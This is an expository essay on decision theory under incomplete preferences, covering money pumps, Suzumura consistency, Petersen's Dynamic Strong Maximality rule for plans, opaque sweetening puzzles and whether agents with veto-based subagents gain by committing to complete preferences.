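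The teacher would be making a mistake if she ranked Carol above Ann, because she would violate Suzumura consistency, the condition that no cycle of "at least as preferred as" steps contains a strict preference. The economist Kotaro Suzumura, who proposed the condition in 1976, proved that preferences meet it if and only if they have a complete and transitive extension, which fills in the missing comparisons and leaves the existing ones unchanged. The teacher could complete her ranking by putting Ann above Carol.

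Bradley compares three rules for choosing from a set:

- **Optimality:** an option is permissible if it is at least as preferred as every other option.
- **Maximality:** an option is permissible if the agent doesn't strictly prefer any other option to it.
- **Strong maximality:** the agent first eliminates every option to which it strictly prefers another. It then eliminates any option that it ranks equal to an eliminated one, and repeats this second step until it finds no more. Whatever is left is permissible.

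Optimality is too strict for an agent with gaps. It would permit neither the law job nor the orchestra job, because neither is at least as preferred as the other. Maximality permits both. But if the three students are competing for one prize, maximality lets the teacher give it to Carol but not to Bob, even though she ranks them equally. Strong maximality eliminates Bob because Ann ranks above him, then Carol because she ranks equal to Bob, and leaves Ann. Bradley prefers this result on the grounds that an agent should treat options alike if it is indifferent between them.

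One might object that the teacher ranks nobody above Carol, so excluding her reintroduces the comparison between Ann and Carol that the teacher declined to make. Bradley considers a similar worry, that the rule tacitly assumes that indifference is transitive, and thinks that stating the rule as a process of elimination should ease it. The worry doesn't arise for the agent with the two job offers. That agent's preferences are transitive, and Bradley proves that strong maximality and maximality then permit the same options.

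He also proves that strong maximality always leaves at least one option in a finite set if and only if the agent is Suzumura consistent. The rule fails for the agent with intransitive indifference, which strictly prefers A+ to A but is indifferent between B and each of them. The rule eliminates A because the agent prefers A+, then B because the agent is indifferent between B and A, and then A+ because the agent is indifferent between A+ and B, which leaves no options.

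### The two conditions

Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) applies this rule to plans. A plan is permissible at a node if and only if

- (a) it is strongly maximal among the plans still available there, and
- (b) no other plan that satisfies (a) was more choiceworthy earlier.

To state the second condition more exactly, let P(n) be the set of plans available at node n, let n₀ be the first node, and let SM(S) be the set of strongly maximal members of a set S. Then (b) excludes a plan p at node n if some plan q in SM(P(n)) was also in SM(P(n₀)) and p was not, whether or not the agent prefers q to p. Petersen's summary instead describes a plan that was "previously strictly dominated by any other such plan", which would be too weak if taken literally. In the single-souring tree, the agent at node 2 has only A- and B left. B has never dominated A-, and the plan that did, keeping A, is no longer available.

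Because (b) only chooses among plans that already satisfy (a), it works as a tie-breaker and never makes the agent act against a preference.

In the single-souring tree, the agent has three plans at node 1:

- Keep A. DSM allows this.
- Move on and take B. DSM allows this too, since the agent doesn't strictly prefer any other plan.
- Move on and take A-. DSM forbids this, because the agent strictly prefers to keep A.

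If the agent moves on, both A- and B satisfy (a) at node 2. Only the plan that led to B was strongly maximal at node 1, so (b) excludes A-.

The single-sweetening tree also has three plans:

- Keep A. DSM forbids this, because the agent strictly prefers to make both exchanges and get A+.
- Exchange A for B and keep B. DSM allows this.
- Exchange A for B and then B for A+. DSM allows this.

The agent therefore has to give up A at node 1, although it doesn't prefer B to A and may end up with B.

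In Gustafsson's four-node pump, the five plans lead to A-, A--, B, B- and A, and only those leading to A and B are strongly maximal. So the agent must refuse A- at node 1 and loses nothing by doing so. In Hammond's tree, where one branch offers A- or B and the other offers A or B-, the agent may take either branch but must then choose the job at full pay.

### Certainty

Petersen's first proposition is that a myopic agent is unexploitable under certainty, meaning in trees without chance events, if it is Suzumura consistent and uses ordinary strong maximality. A forcing pump would have to lead the agent through a series of exchanges that it strictly prefers to make, and leave it with something it strictly disprefers to what it had at the start. Those preferences would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency rules out. If the agent has more than one permissible option at some step, the pump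 isn't forcing.

This doesn't contradict Gustafsson. Gustafsson's agent pays because of the precaution principle, while Petersen counts a pump as forcing only if the agent's preferences themselves compel it to pay. So the proposition is weaker than it sounds, and it leaves open whether rationality requires anything more than acting on one's preferences.

The second proposition, on opportunism, concerns a naive chooser, which at each node may adopt any plan that DSM allows there. Petersen proves that under certainty a plan is permissible at one node if and only if its continuation is permissible at the next. The agent can therefore reach all the endings that were strongly maximal at the outset, and no others.

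The proof relies on a property Bradley calls Set Contraction: an option that is permissible in a set is also permissible in any subset that contains it. Strong maximality has this property because removing options can only remove reasons for eliminating others. The argument below assumes that the agent follows DSM from the start.

1. The tree has finitely many plans and the agent is Suzumura consistent, so at least one plan is strongly maximal at the first node. Condition (b) excludes none of these plans. The agent adopts one of them, p, and takes its first step.
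2. At the next node fewer plans are available, but p is still among them. By Set Contraction, p satisfies (a). It was strongly maximal at the outset, so no other plan was more choiceworthy, and it satisfies (b) as well. So p is still permissible.
3. Suppose that some other plan q is also permissible at this node but wasn't strongly maximal at the outset. Since p satisfies (a) here and was strongly maximal at the outset, (b) excludes q, which contradicts the supposition.
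4. So even if the agent now drops p for another plan, the new plan was also strongly maximal at the outset. The same reasoning applies at every later node until the agent reaches an ending.

An ending is never strongly maximal if the agent strictly prefers another available one, so the agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. It can change its mind along the way as often as it likes. Only step 3 uses the backward-looking condition (b) to exclude a plan. Without that condition, the agent in the single-souring tree could leave A intending to take B and then take A-. If an agent has departed from every plan that was strongly maximal at the outset, DSM lets it choose among the best plans that remain, even though it would have rejected them earlier.

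### Chance events

Petersen calls the result under certainty unsurprising. The third proposition extends it to trees with chance events, where a plan must specify what the agent will do in every contingency. Petersen represents the agent by a set of functions, as in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, and assumes that a plan's value under each function is the probability-weighted average of the values of its possible continuations.

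The proposition needs two more assumptions. The first is that preferences are stable, so the agent's ranking of two plans doesn't change as it moves through the tree. The second, which Petersen calls plan-independent probabilities, is that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

To see why these assumptions help, suppose the agent's plan involves a coin toss, and that if the coin landed heads, the agent would strictly prefer some other continuation to the planned one. The agent could then put the better continuation into its plan before the toss. The revised plan would match the original on tails and be better on heads, so the agent would strictly prefer it before the toss, and the original plan wouldn't have been permissible. This reasoning would fail if revising the plan for heads also made heads less likely.

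DSM permits the lawyer who gave up A for a gamble on higher pay, and lost, to accept a later offer of A-. Thornley had to add an exception to allow this. DSM needs no exception, because gambling and accepting A- after a loss is a better plan than gambling and refusing it.

The guarantee is weaker under uncertainty, however, because it covers plans and not results. Suppose that someone tosses a fair coin after the agent gives up A in the single-souring tree, and that the agent then chooses between A- and B whichever way it lands. One plan is to take A- on heads and B on tails. With the two utility functions used earlier, the plans have these expected utilities:

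| Plan | Pay function | Music function |
|---|---|---|
| Keep A | 10 | 2 |
| Give up A, take B either way | 5 | 8 |
| Give up A, take A- on heads and B on tails | 7 | 4.5 |
| Give up A, take A- either way | 9 | 1 |

Only the last plan is worse than another on both functions, so DSM allows the first three. An agent that follows it may give up A, see the coin land heads, and take A-. This isn't a sure loss, since the same plan would have brought the orchestra job on tails. But the commenter's version of Thornley's rule would have made the agent take B in either case. DSM excludes the mixed plan only if a better plan is available. For example, suppose the agent could toss its own coin at the start, keeping A on heads and going for B on tails. That plan would be worth 7.5 on one function and 5 on the other, more than the mixed plan on both.

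### Backward induction

The next three propositions concern sophisticated choosers, which use backward induction. Backward induction gives no single prediction at a preferential gap. In 1995, Rabinowicz proposed a remedy that Petersen calls the splitting procedure. The agent splits the problem into versions that each assume a different choice at the node with the gap. It solves each version and then picks its favourite solution. An agent that reasons this way keeps to its plan unless it has a positive reason to depart from it.

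According to the fourth proposition, splitting combined with ordinary strong maximality doesn't make every Suzumura consistent agent opportunistic. This is because backward induction compares options locally, and an option may survive a comparison only because an earlier step eliminated the option that beats it. Suppose the teacher has a fourth student, Dan, with 60–85 in maths and 58–64 in English. She ranks Bob above Dan because Bob is ahead in English and level in maths. Dan is level with Ann in both subjects, so she leaves those two unranked. She can give the prize to Dan now, or wait and then choose between Ann and Bob.

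If she waits, she will choose Ann, so by backward induction her first choice is between Dan and Ann. She can't rank them, so she may give the prize to Dan. But she ranks Bob above Dan, and she could have given the prize to Bob. She misses this sure gain because, if she had waited, she would have chosen Ann, whom she ranks above Bob.

Transitivity would prevent this by requiring her to rank Ann above Dan. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* (2011) reaches a related result for agents whose probabilities are indeterminate. Backward induction that keeps all acceptable plans at each node selects the same plans as choosing among complete plans, if the agent uses either maximality or E-admissibility. E-admissibility permits a plan if it is best according to at least one of the agent's probability functions. The result doesn't hold for the other rules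 the paper examines.

DSM solves the teacher's problem without transitivity. At her first choice, (b) compares how the plans stand among all three, not just among those that survived backward induction. Giving the prize to Ann is strongly maximal in the full set and giving it to Dan isn't, so (b) excludes giving it to Dan. The fifth proposition states that, under certainty, a Suzumura consistent agent that combines DSM with backward induction and splitting always reaches a strongly maximal ending. In a later talk, *Dynamic Consistency with Preferential Gaps*, Petersen reports the same pattern, in which maximality with backward induction isn't enough for consistency over time, even when preferences contain no cycles, but another rule is enough, with or without uncertainty.

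The sixth proposition is the most general. Under uncertainty, given stable preferences and the same way of valuing plans, a plan is permissible at a node by DSM-based backward induction if and only if its continuation is permissible at the next node. This holds even when probabilities depend on the agent's plans. Petersen mentions Skyrms and Rothfus's version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In a simple case of this kind, a reliable predictor puts a million dollars in a glass box only if it expects the agent, on seeing the money, to leave a further thousand dollars on the table. Beforehand, planning to leave the thousand looks best because that plan makes the million likely. Once the agent sees the million, it would rather take both. A naive chooser would plan to leave the thousand and then take it, whereas a sophisticated chooser would foresee this and not adopt the plan.

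Such consistency can lose an agent money, since an agent able to hold itself to the first plan would probably find the million in the box. But an expected-utility maximizer that reasons by backward induction loses out in the same way, so the example doesn't count against preferential gaps. Petersen omits the proofs for resolute choosers, because they never follow a plan that looked worse than another at the start.

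### The cost of looking back

DSM violates Decision-Tree Separability. At node 2 of the single-souring tree, it allows only B, but it would allow either B or A- if the agent faced that choice on its own. Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs applies to DSM as much as to Thornley's rule. Petersen's theorems show only that looking back avoids losses, which doesn't answer the objection.

The complaint would be hard to avoid for any rule that allows gaps. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) finds that almost no rule except maximizing expected utility will, in general, choose the same way in part of a tree whether or not that part belongs to a larger one. Other rules can do so if one restricts the trees or the rule. Demanding separability therefore comes close to demanding expected utility maximization. A defender of expected utility theory may count this in its favour,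 but someone who doubts completeness has equal reason to doubt the demand for separability.

Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, defends a similar position with a puzzle about a traveller who can't compare a diving holiday with a safari. He concludes that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still be rational over a sequence of choices, and suggests that the link between preference and rational permission is subtler than people usually assume. DSM is an example of such a link, because it permits only one of A- and B at node 2 even though the agent has no preference between them.

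### What the propositions assume

Wentworth suggested that examples with small trees rule out too many trades, and that the trouble they show would matter less in a larger world. Petersen replies that the proofs make no assumption about the tree's size or complexity. They do assume that the tree is finite and that the agent can work through it, which quickly becomes demanding as the tree grows. Suppose that an agent faces four rounds, and in each one someone tosses a coin and then makes an offer that the agent can accept or refuse. If we distinguish situations only by the coin results so far, a plan has to cover 2 situations in the first round, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and 16 in the fourth. That makes 30 yes-or-no decisions, so there are 2³⁰ possible plans, or more than a billion.

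An expected-utility maximizer can avoid listing all its plans, because once it has solved the later part of a decision tree, it can replace that part with a single number. *Normal Form Backward Induction for Decision Trees with Coherent Lower Previsions* explains that no single expectation can replace that part for an agent that can't rank all its plans, so the agent has to carry a set of plans back from each node. These sets may be large if many plans are unranked. Petersen doesn't consider whether an agent with limited computing power could follow DSM approximately, or what it would lose by doing so.

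The propositions also leave out agents whose preferences change along the way, such as a lawyer who comes to like the law more as she practises it. Petersen works with precise beliefs throughout to simplify the analysis, although the underlying representation theorem, from Richard Bradley's 2017 book *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, also covers agents with imprecise beliefs.

A more important assumption is that the agent knows its tree, or at least has probabilities for the ways it might continue. Suppose that in the single-sweetening tree the agent believes it will get no further offers after exchanging A for B. DSM then lets it keep A, and it may learn too late that it could have had A+. Petersen attributes this to ignorance, since an agent that was indifferent between A and B could make the same mistake. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen makes the stronger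 claim that agents with and without complete preferences will make mistakes in the same kinds of situation.

That seems too strong. In the tree of surprise offers that caused problems for Thornley's rule, only the agent with a preferential gap could end up with B- when it could have had B. Petersen's extension of DSM to surprises doesn't prevent this, because it ignores what the untaken branches would have become.

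Surprises also create a difficulty for agents that are only Suzumura consistent. If the teacher thinks that Ann and Dan are the only candidates, she may give the prize to Dan. If she then learns that she can transfer it to Bob, but no longer to Ann, neither of her remaining options is strongly maximal among all three students. With a transitive ranking, she would have preferred Ann to Dan and avoided this position. Petersen therefore assumes transitivity when dealing with surprises. Petersen's later paper, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, has been accepted by the journal *Theory and Decision*. Its abstract, on the philosophy website PhilPeople, also concerns incomplete but transitive preferences and describes a search for the most permissive rule based on them. Under certainty, DSM is already the most permissive rule for such agents, since it allows every plan that no other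 plan beats, and a rule that allowed any more would allow a loss.

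## Transitivity and gambles without completeness

Petersen keeps transitivity while giving up completeness. Money pumps provide few reasons for that combination, because most of the pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, though there may be good reasons of other kinds. Gustafsson defends the axioms in a fixed order, starting with completeness. His argument for transitivity assumes completeness, his argument for independence assumes both, and his argument for continuity assumes all three. Some weaker conditions have pumps that work whether or not the agent's preferences are complete.

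| Condition | Does Gustafsson's argument for it assume completeness? |
|---|---|
| No cycles of strict preference | No |
| Suzumura consistency | No |
| Transitivity | Yes |
| Adding the same chance of a third prospect never reverses a strict preference | No |
| Adding the same chance of a third prospect preserves a strict preference (independence) | Yes |
| Continuity | Yes |

### Intransitive preferences with a gap

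Let A, B and C be any three prospects for the moment, not the two jobs, and suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C. Transitivity requires it to prefer A to C. If it prefers C to A instead, it has a cycle, and Gustafsson and Rabinowicz's pump makes it pay. If it is indifferent between A and C, Gustafsson derives a cycle in three steps:

1. The agent prefers A to B by some margin, so there is a slightly worse version of A, A-, that it still prefers to B.
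2. Since it is indifferent between C and A, it prefers C to A-.
3. It therefore prefers B to C, C to A-, and A- to B.

Step 2 fails if the agent has a gap between A and C, because making A slightly worse need not make the agent prefer C. Gustafsson's second derivation uses gambles over A, B and C, but it also requires the agent to rank C at least as high as A. An agent with this gap satisfies even Suzumura consistency, so Gustafsson's only ground for calling its preferences irrational is that they are incomplete.

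Gustafsson (2016) had already argued, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, that the money pump for transitivity fails if rationality permits incomplete preferences and works if preferences must be complete but may be indeterminate. On the latter view, someone torn between careers in law and the clarinet either prefers one or is indifferent, but it is indeterminate which. If the agent's preferences are complete, then however the indeterminacy is settled, the agent prefers A to C, is indifferent, or prefers C to A. Preferring A to C respects transitivity, and the other two lead to a cycle. If preferences may be incomplete, the agent may instead have a gap between A and C, which neither respects transitivity nor leads to a cycle.

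A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* tried to build a money pump for the case with the gap. The agent first chooses freely between A and C, and will sometimes take C. It can then pay a cent to exchange C for B, and another cent to exchange B for A. It prefers each exchange when considered on its own, and it ends up with A minus two cents when it could have had A for nothing.

Thornley replied that foresight blocks this pump. An agent that knows the offers in advance will predict that it would make both exchanges. Its first choice is then effectively between A and A minus two cents, so it takes A.

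This reply is incomplete. If the agent would make the last exchange, then at the middle step it is effectively choosing between C and A minus two cents, and it presumably has a gap between those too. So it can't predict that it would continue. The problem has the same form as the single-souring tree. Thornley is still right that the pump doesn't force a loss, but backward induction alone doesn't guarantee that the agent avoids one.

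His own rule doesn't guarantee it either, because its proof assumes transitive strict preferences. Suppose the agent takes C and then keeps it to avoid ending up with something worse than A. It has passed up B minus a cent, which it prefers to C. Comparing whole plans at the start works better. Since the agent also prefers A to both B minus a cent and A minus two cents, taking A is the only plan that no other plan beats.

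The commenter then changed the game so that taking A at the start costs a cent. An agent that expects to make both exchanges still takes A, since it would rather lose one cent than two. But if A is free and nobody offers the exchanges, it sometimes takes C. The commenter concluded that the agent seems to pay to have fewer options. Thornley found this odd and was inclined to call it irrational, but pointed out that the agent doesn't pursue a dominated strategy in either game.

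An agent that doesn't know the offers in advance can't protect itself this way. Once it has taken C, it will follow its preferences and make both exchanges. Thornley allowed that this may be a reason to expect advanced AI systems to have transitive preferences, whether or not those preferences are complete.

### Independence and continuity

An agent that violates part of the independence axiom can be money-pumped even if its preferences are incomplete. Suppose it prefers X to Y, but prefers a coin toss between Y and Z to a coin toss between X and Z. It holds the toss between Y and Z, with Y on heads. Before the toss, someone offers to let it keep this gamble for a small fee. If it refuses and the coin lands heads, it will be offered X in exchange for Y. It would accept, so refusing the first offer amounts to taking the toss between X and Z. It prefers the toss between Y and Z even after subtracting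 the fee, so it pays, although it could have kept that gamble for free by refusing both offers.

This pump does not require completeness. But if the agent has a gap between the two gambles, it does not prefer paying to refusing, so the pump fails. Gustafsson again needs completeness to exclude that case. An agent with gaps can still satisfy independence, and one whose preferences fit a set of utility functions always does.

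Continuity has the least support, since violating it need not lead to a sure loss, as Bales noted. Gustafsson describes his own argument for continuity as only almost a money pump, because the exploiter has to accept some chance, however small, of giving the agent something in return. He also cites a rule that gives absolute priority to avoiding the worst outcomes. This rule violates continuity but satisfies the other three axioms.

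Another of Gustafsson's money pumps does not require complete preferences. It targets a pattern of choices described by the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The pump relies on the principle that deducting a fee from every prize makes a gamble worse if the chances stay the same, even if the prizes now come up in different circumstances. This principle is hard to deny for sums of money, but philosophers disagree about it when the agent can't compare the prizes.

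### Two closed boxes

The disagreement began with a puzzle in Hare's *Take the sugar* (2010). In a version with the two jobs, a fair coin decides which of two closed boxes holds a contract for the law job (A) and which holds one for the orchestra job (B). Someone then adds $1,000 to the first box, so that it holds either A+ or B+, though a dollar would be enough for the puzzle. The agent must choose a box without knowing how the coin landed.

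| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First box, with the money | A+ | B+ |
| First box, without the money | A | B |
| Second box | B | A |

The agent can choose only between the first box with the money and the second box. The middle row is there for comparison.

One argument for taking the money depends only on the chances of each outcome. Each box gives an even chance of either job, and the first box pays $1,000 more in both cases. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) state the principle this argument uses in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome that either might produce, it is at least as likely as the other to produce something at least as preferred as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. Both boxes have a one in two chance of producing something at least as preferred as A, and the same chance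 for B. Only the first can produce something at least as preferred as A+ or B+. So stochastic dominance requires the agent to prefer the first box.

The first box has the higher expected utility on both of the utility functions used earlier. If the extra $1,000 is worth one point on each, B+ scores 6 on pay and 9 on music. The first box then has an expected utility of 8.5 on pay and 6 on music, compared with 7.5 and 5 for the second. Hare's own view, prospectism, belongs to a family of views that rank gambles this way.

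The opposing argument depends on considering each result of the coin toss separately. If the coin landed heads, the agent is choosing between A+ and B, and if it landed tails, between B+ and A. The agent has no preference in either case, so it already knows that it doesn't prefer what is in the first box to what is in the second. It seems odd, then, for rationality to require the agent to prefer the first box.

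Doody, in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, shows that the conflict involves four principles that no theory allowing such gaps can satisfy together:

- **Neutrality:** if two gambles give the same outcomes with the same probabilities, the agent must be indifferent between them.
- **Strict dominance:** if one gamble has a preferred outcome in every state, the agent must prefer that gamble.
- **Sensitivity to sweetening:** if the agent prefers X to Y and is indifferent between Y and Z, it must prefer X to Z.
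- **The Never Worse Principle:** if there is no state in which the agent prefers X's outcome to Y's, rationality doesn't require it to prefer X to Y.

Strict dominance requires the agent to prefer the first box with the money to the first box without it. Neutrality requires the agent to be indifferent between the first box without the money and the second box. Sensitivity to sweetening then requires the agent to prefer the first box with the money to the second box, but under the Never Worse Principle, it doesn't have to.

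Most of the dispute is over whether to give up neutrality or the Never Worse Principle. According to neutrality, states matter only because they determine the outcomes and their probabilities. Hare argues that anything said for the second box applies equally to the first, while the money is a reason only for the first. Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield, and separately Miriam Schoenfield, defended principles close to the Never Worse Principle in 2014. Schoenfield worries that rules which violate it make demands that go beyond what we care about, which is getting something of value. Doody thinks the best reason for accepting either principle is also a reason for rejecting the other, so an appeal to neutrality won't persuade someone who starts from the Never Worse Principle.

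### The cost of the Never Worse Principle

The three-row table shows that an agent that obeys the Never Worse Principle and accepts neutrality and strict dominance may have to break one part of transitivity. In *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity*, Doody (2019) uses a version of the principle that forbids an agent to disprefer an option that never does worse than the alternative. Doody argues for the stronger conclusion that any plausible theory for agents with gaps that obeys this version will sometimes let an agent prefer X to Y and Y to Z without preferring X to Z. The argument has the further premise that such an agent is open to a money pump. Doody accepts that gaps already expose agents to money pumps, but argues that the pump for transitivity is more serious than the one for completeness.

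That further premise depends on how the agent regards X and Z. If the agent is indifferent between them, Gustafsson's three steps lead to a cycle. If it has a gap between them, his 2016 argument implies that the pump for transitivity fails. The Never Worse Principle rules out preferring X to Z when Z never does worse, but it allows a gap. So the result counts against the principle for anyone who values transitivity for its own sake, but it doesn't show that agents who follow the principle will lose money.

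A stronger principle does produce cycles. Francis and Gustafsson consider a rule on which the agent must prefer one gamble to another if it prefers the outcome in at least one state and never prefers the other gamble's outcome. They apply it to three gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A+ | B | A |
| Gamble 2 | A | A+ | B |
| Gamble 3 | B | A | A+ |

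Gamble 1 is better than gamble 2 in the first state, and the agent can't compare them in the other two, so the rule favours gamble 1. For the same reason, it favours gamble 2 over gamble 3 and gamble 3 over gamble 1. This is a cycle of strict preference, which the money pump with foresight can exploit without assuming completeness. Defenders of the Never Worse Principle can reject the stronger rule, as Doody does, but Francis and Gustafsson think that the usual reasons for ignoring states where the agent has no preference support both the principle and the rule.

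### An argument for taking the money

Francis and Gustafsson also reject the appeal to what the agent would prefer if it knew how the coin had landed. Suppose one bet gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives A on heads and A+ on tails. The agent knows that it will prefer one bet to the other once it sees the coin, but it should still be indifferent now. So an agent shouldn't always adopt an attitude just because it knows a better-informed version of itself would have it. Someone who wants the agent to adopt its future lack of preference in the case of the boxes has to explain why that attitude is special.

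They think a concern for outcomes supports taking the money once one considers what makes the outcomes attractive. The boxes give the same chance of musical fulfilment, but the first pays more on average. In their second example, one job offers $160,000 with 35 days of holiday, and the alternative is an even chance of $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days, which averages $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values money and holidays in proportion to their amounts would presumably prefer the certain offer, even if she couldn't rank it against either of the other packages. A preference between gambles therefore needn't come from an overall preference between any of their outcomes.

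Their main argument has three premises. The first is transitivity. The second is the sure-thing principle, which allows an agent to ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome. The third is that if one outcome is at least as good as another in every respect the agent cares about, and a coin toss decides between them, the agent doesn't mind which comes with heads and which with tails. This premise covers only outcomes the agent can compare.

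To apply the argument to the jobs, let U be unemployment, with no pay and no music, so that both A and B are at least as good as U in every respect. Consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | A | B | U |
| Gamble 2 | U | B | A |
| Gamble 3 | B | U | A |
| Gamble 4 | B | A | U |

1. Gambles 1 and 2 differ only in which state brings A and which brings U. Those outcomes are comparable, so the agent is indifferent between the gambles.
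2. Gambles 2 and 3 swap U and B, and gambles 3 and 4 swap U and A. The agent is indifferent in both cases for the same reason.
3. By transitivity, it is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4.
4. Those two gambles have the same outcome in state 3. By the sure-thing principle, the agent doesn't mind which of the other two states brings A and which brings B.

The agent should therefore be indifferent between the second box and the first box without the money, even though it can't compare A and B. It prefers the first box with the money to the first box without it, so by transitivity it prefers the first box with the money to the second box.

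One might object that the third premise is already close to stochastic dominance. Francis and Gustafsson reply that the puzzle casts doubt on stochastic reasoning only where outcomes are incomparable, and that giving up the third premise would mean abandoning almost all such reasoning. Bader's *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (2017) also defends stochastic dominance for incomplete rankings.

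A defender of the Never Worse Principle can more easily resist the other two premises, transitivity and the sure-thing principle. Francis and Gustafsson grant that transitivity may be less compelling if gaps are permissible, and note that one of the money pumps for it assumes completeness, but they still find it more compelling than the Never Worse Principle. The sure-thing principle closely resembles the strongest form of independence, on which adding the same chance of a third prospect never changes how two prospects compare. Gustafsson's money pump for that form of independence also assumes completeness. So anyone who allows gaps needs a reason to accept these premises other than the threat of a forced loss.

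### What an exploiter could gain

Neither way of choosing between the boxes gives an exploiter a sure gain. Suppose an agent follows the Never Worse Principle, has no preference between the boxes, and holds the first box with the $1,000. It may exchange this for the second box, and then exchange that for the first box without the money. It would then have its original job contract but $1,000 less, whichever way the coin landed. But it doesn't have to make either exchange, and it won't make both if it refuses anything worse than an option it has already turned down.

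An agent that follows stochastic dominance would refuse the opening exchange, but it could still lose money on other offers. Suppose it holds the second box and pays $500 to exchange it for the first, which it prefers. It then opens both boxes. Whichever way the coin landed, the agent has no preference between the two contracts, so it may exchange back. It would then have paid $500 for a contract it could have kept for free. Peterson (2015) objects along these lines in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument* that Hare's view permits a sure loss, even though it doesn't require one. *Ensemble prospectism* proposes a refinement of Hare's view that is immune to Peterson's pump.

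Elga and Gustafsson's ambiguity-averse agent had to pay because its preference would reverse whatever it learned. Here the preference turns into a preferential gap, so the agent can keep the contract from the first box. An agent that compares whole plans won't adopt a plan to exchange back however the coin lands, because that plan has the same result as keeping the second box and throwing away $500. It may still plan to exchange back only after heads. If the coin lands heads, the agent will have paid $500 for a contract it started with, but the exploiter can't be sure the coin will land heads.

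## Whether an agent would commit itself to complete preferences

An agent might do better without preferential gaps even if no exploiter can be sure of profiting from them. John Wentworth and David Lorell, to whom *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies, argued in 2023 that an agent with gaps could gain by committing itself in advance to act on more complete preferences, whether or not anyone is trying to exploit it. If they are right, an agent that can plan ahead or modify itself has a motive to close its own gaps.

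Wentworth earlier defended incomplete preferences by comparing an agent that has them to a committee whose members can each veto a change. The new argument is that the members of such a committee may all gain by giving up their vetoes.

### Subagents with vetoes

Two complete rankings are enough to reproduce the agent's preferences among the law job (A), the better-paid law job (A+) and the orchestra job (B). A "music subagent" ranks B first, then A+, then A. A "pay subagent" ranks A+ first, then A, then B. They agree only in ranking A+ above A, which is the agent's only strict preference. In mathematics, the order dimension is the smallest number of complete rankings that will reproduce the preferences in this way, and here it is two.

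So far the subagents only describe what the agent prefers. Under the veto rule, which governs how it acts, the agent considers each exchange separately and keeps what it has unless every subagent accepts the exchange. This rule makes the agent miss A+ in the single-sweetening tree.

### A deal between the subagents

Suppose the music subagent values A, A+ and B at 1, 2 and 3, and the pay subagent values them at 2, 3 and 1. The agent will start with A with probability 0.2 and with B with probability 0.8, and it doesn't yet know which. If it starts with A, someone will offer it B for A. If it then has B, whether from the start or through that trade, someone will offer it A+ for B.

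With vetoes, the agent never trades. The pay subagent blocks the exchange of A for B, and the music subagent blocks the exchange of B for A+. Their expected utilities are:

- for the music subagent, 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6;
- for the pay subagent, 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.2.

Now suppose they agree always to accept the first exchange and to accept the second with probability q. The agent will have B by the time the second offer arrives, so it ends up with A+ with probability q and with B otherwise:

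- for the music subagent, 2q + 3(1 − q) = 3 − q, which is more than 2.6 if q is less than 0.4;
- for the pay subagent, 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q, which is more than 1.2 if q is greater than 0.1.

Both therefore gain from any deal with q between 0.1 and 0.4. At 0.25, for example, they expect 2.75 and 1.5.

With vetoes, the agent has a 20 per cent chance of ending up with A and an 80 per cent chance of B. The deal with q = 0.2 improves on this by replacing the chance of A with an equal chance of A+, while leaving the chance of B unchanged. Any two subagents that prefer A+ to A would accept this deal, however much they disagreed about the orchestra. Stronger disagreement would narrow the range of acceptable values of q towards 0.2 but never exclude it.

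The subagents could carry out the deal by drawing lots at the start. With probability q the pay subagent makes every later decision, and otherwise the music subagent does. If the chosen subagent looks ahead, the results are the same as before. The pay subagent goes through B to reach A+, and the music subagent moves to B and stays there. After the draw, the agent acts on a single complete ranking. In this sense the deal commits the agent to complete preferences, although the agent doesn't know beforehand which ones.

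The argument also does not depend on the subagents being real. An agent whose preferences are given by the two utility functions strictly prefers the deal to the vetoes, because both functions give the deal a higher expected utility. If the agent expected to follow the veto rule, it would therefore have a reason to bind itself to the deal.

### Whether the gaps or the veto rule cause the loss

In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a reader asked where Wentworth and Lorell's argument fails. Petersen replied that the argument assumes an agent that looks only one step ahead, treats any later choice as if it led to some default prospect, and departs from its default only for something it strictly prefers. Petersen holds that a different way of choosing avoids the loss without changing the agent's preferences.

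Looking further ahead doesn't prevent the loss by itself. If an agent that has A predicts that the music subagent will later refuse to give up B, the pay subagent will block the first exchange, and the agent will keep A as before. The loss disappears if the subagents vote on whole plans and keep to the result. If the agent starts with A, both subagents prefer the plan that ends with A+ to keeping A. If it starts with B, they can't agree on any change, so it keeps B. The subagents then expect 2.8 and 1.4, the same as in the deal with q = 0.2, and no further deal would help both. The agent still has a preferential gap between A+ and B, and which of the two it ends up with depends on where it started. A commenter on Petersen's article described a similar policy, in which the agent uses its starting position to break ties.

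DSM, Petersen's rule for choosing among plans, also avoids the loss. Before the agent knows which job it will start with, it has six plans:

| Ending if it starts with A | Ending if it starts with B | Music subagent expects | Pay subagent expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| A | A+ | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| B | B | 3 | 1 |
| A+ | B | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| B | A+ | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| A+ | A+ | 2 | 3 |

The first plan, which the veto rule produces, is worse for both subagents than the fourth. The second is worse for both than the last. DSM forbids these two plans and allows the other four, so an agent that starts with A never stays there.

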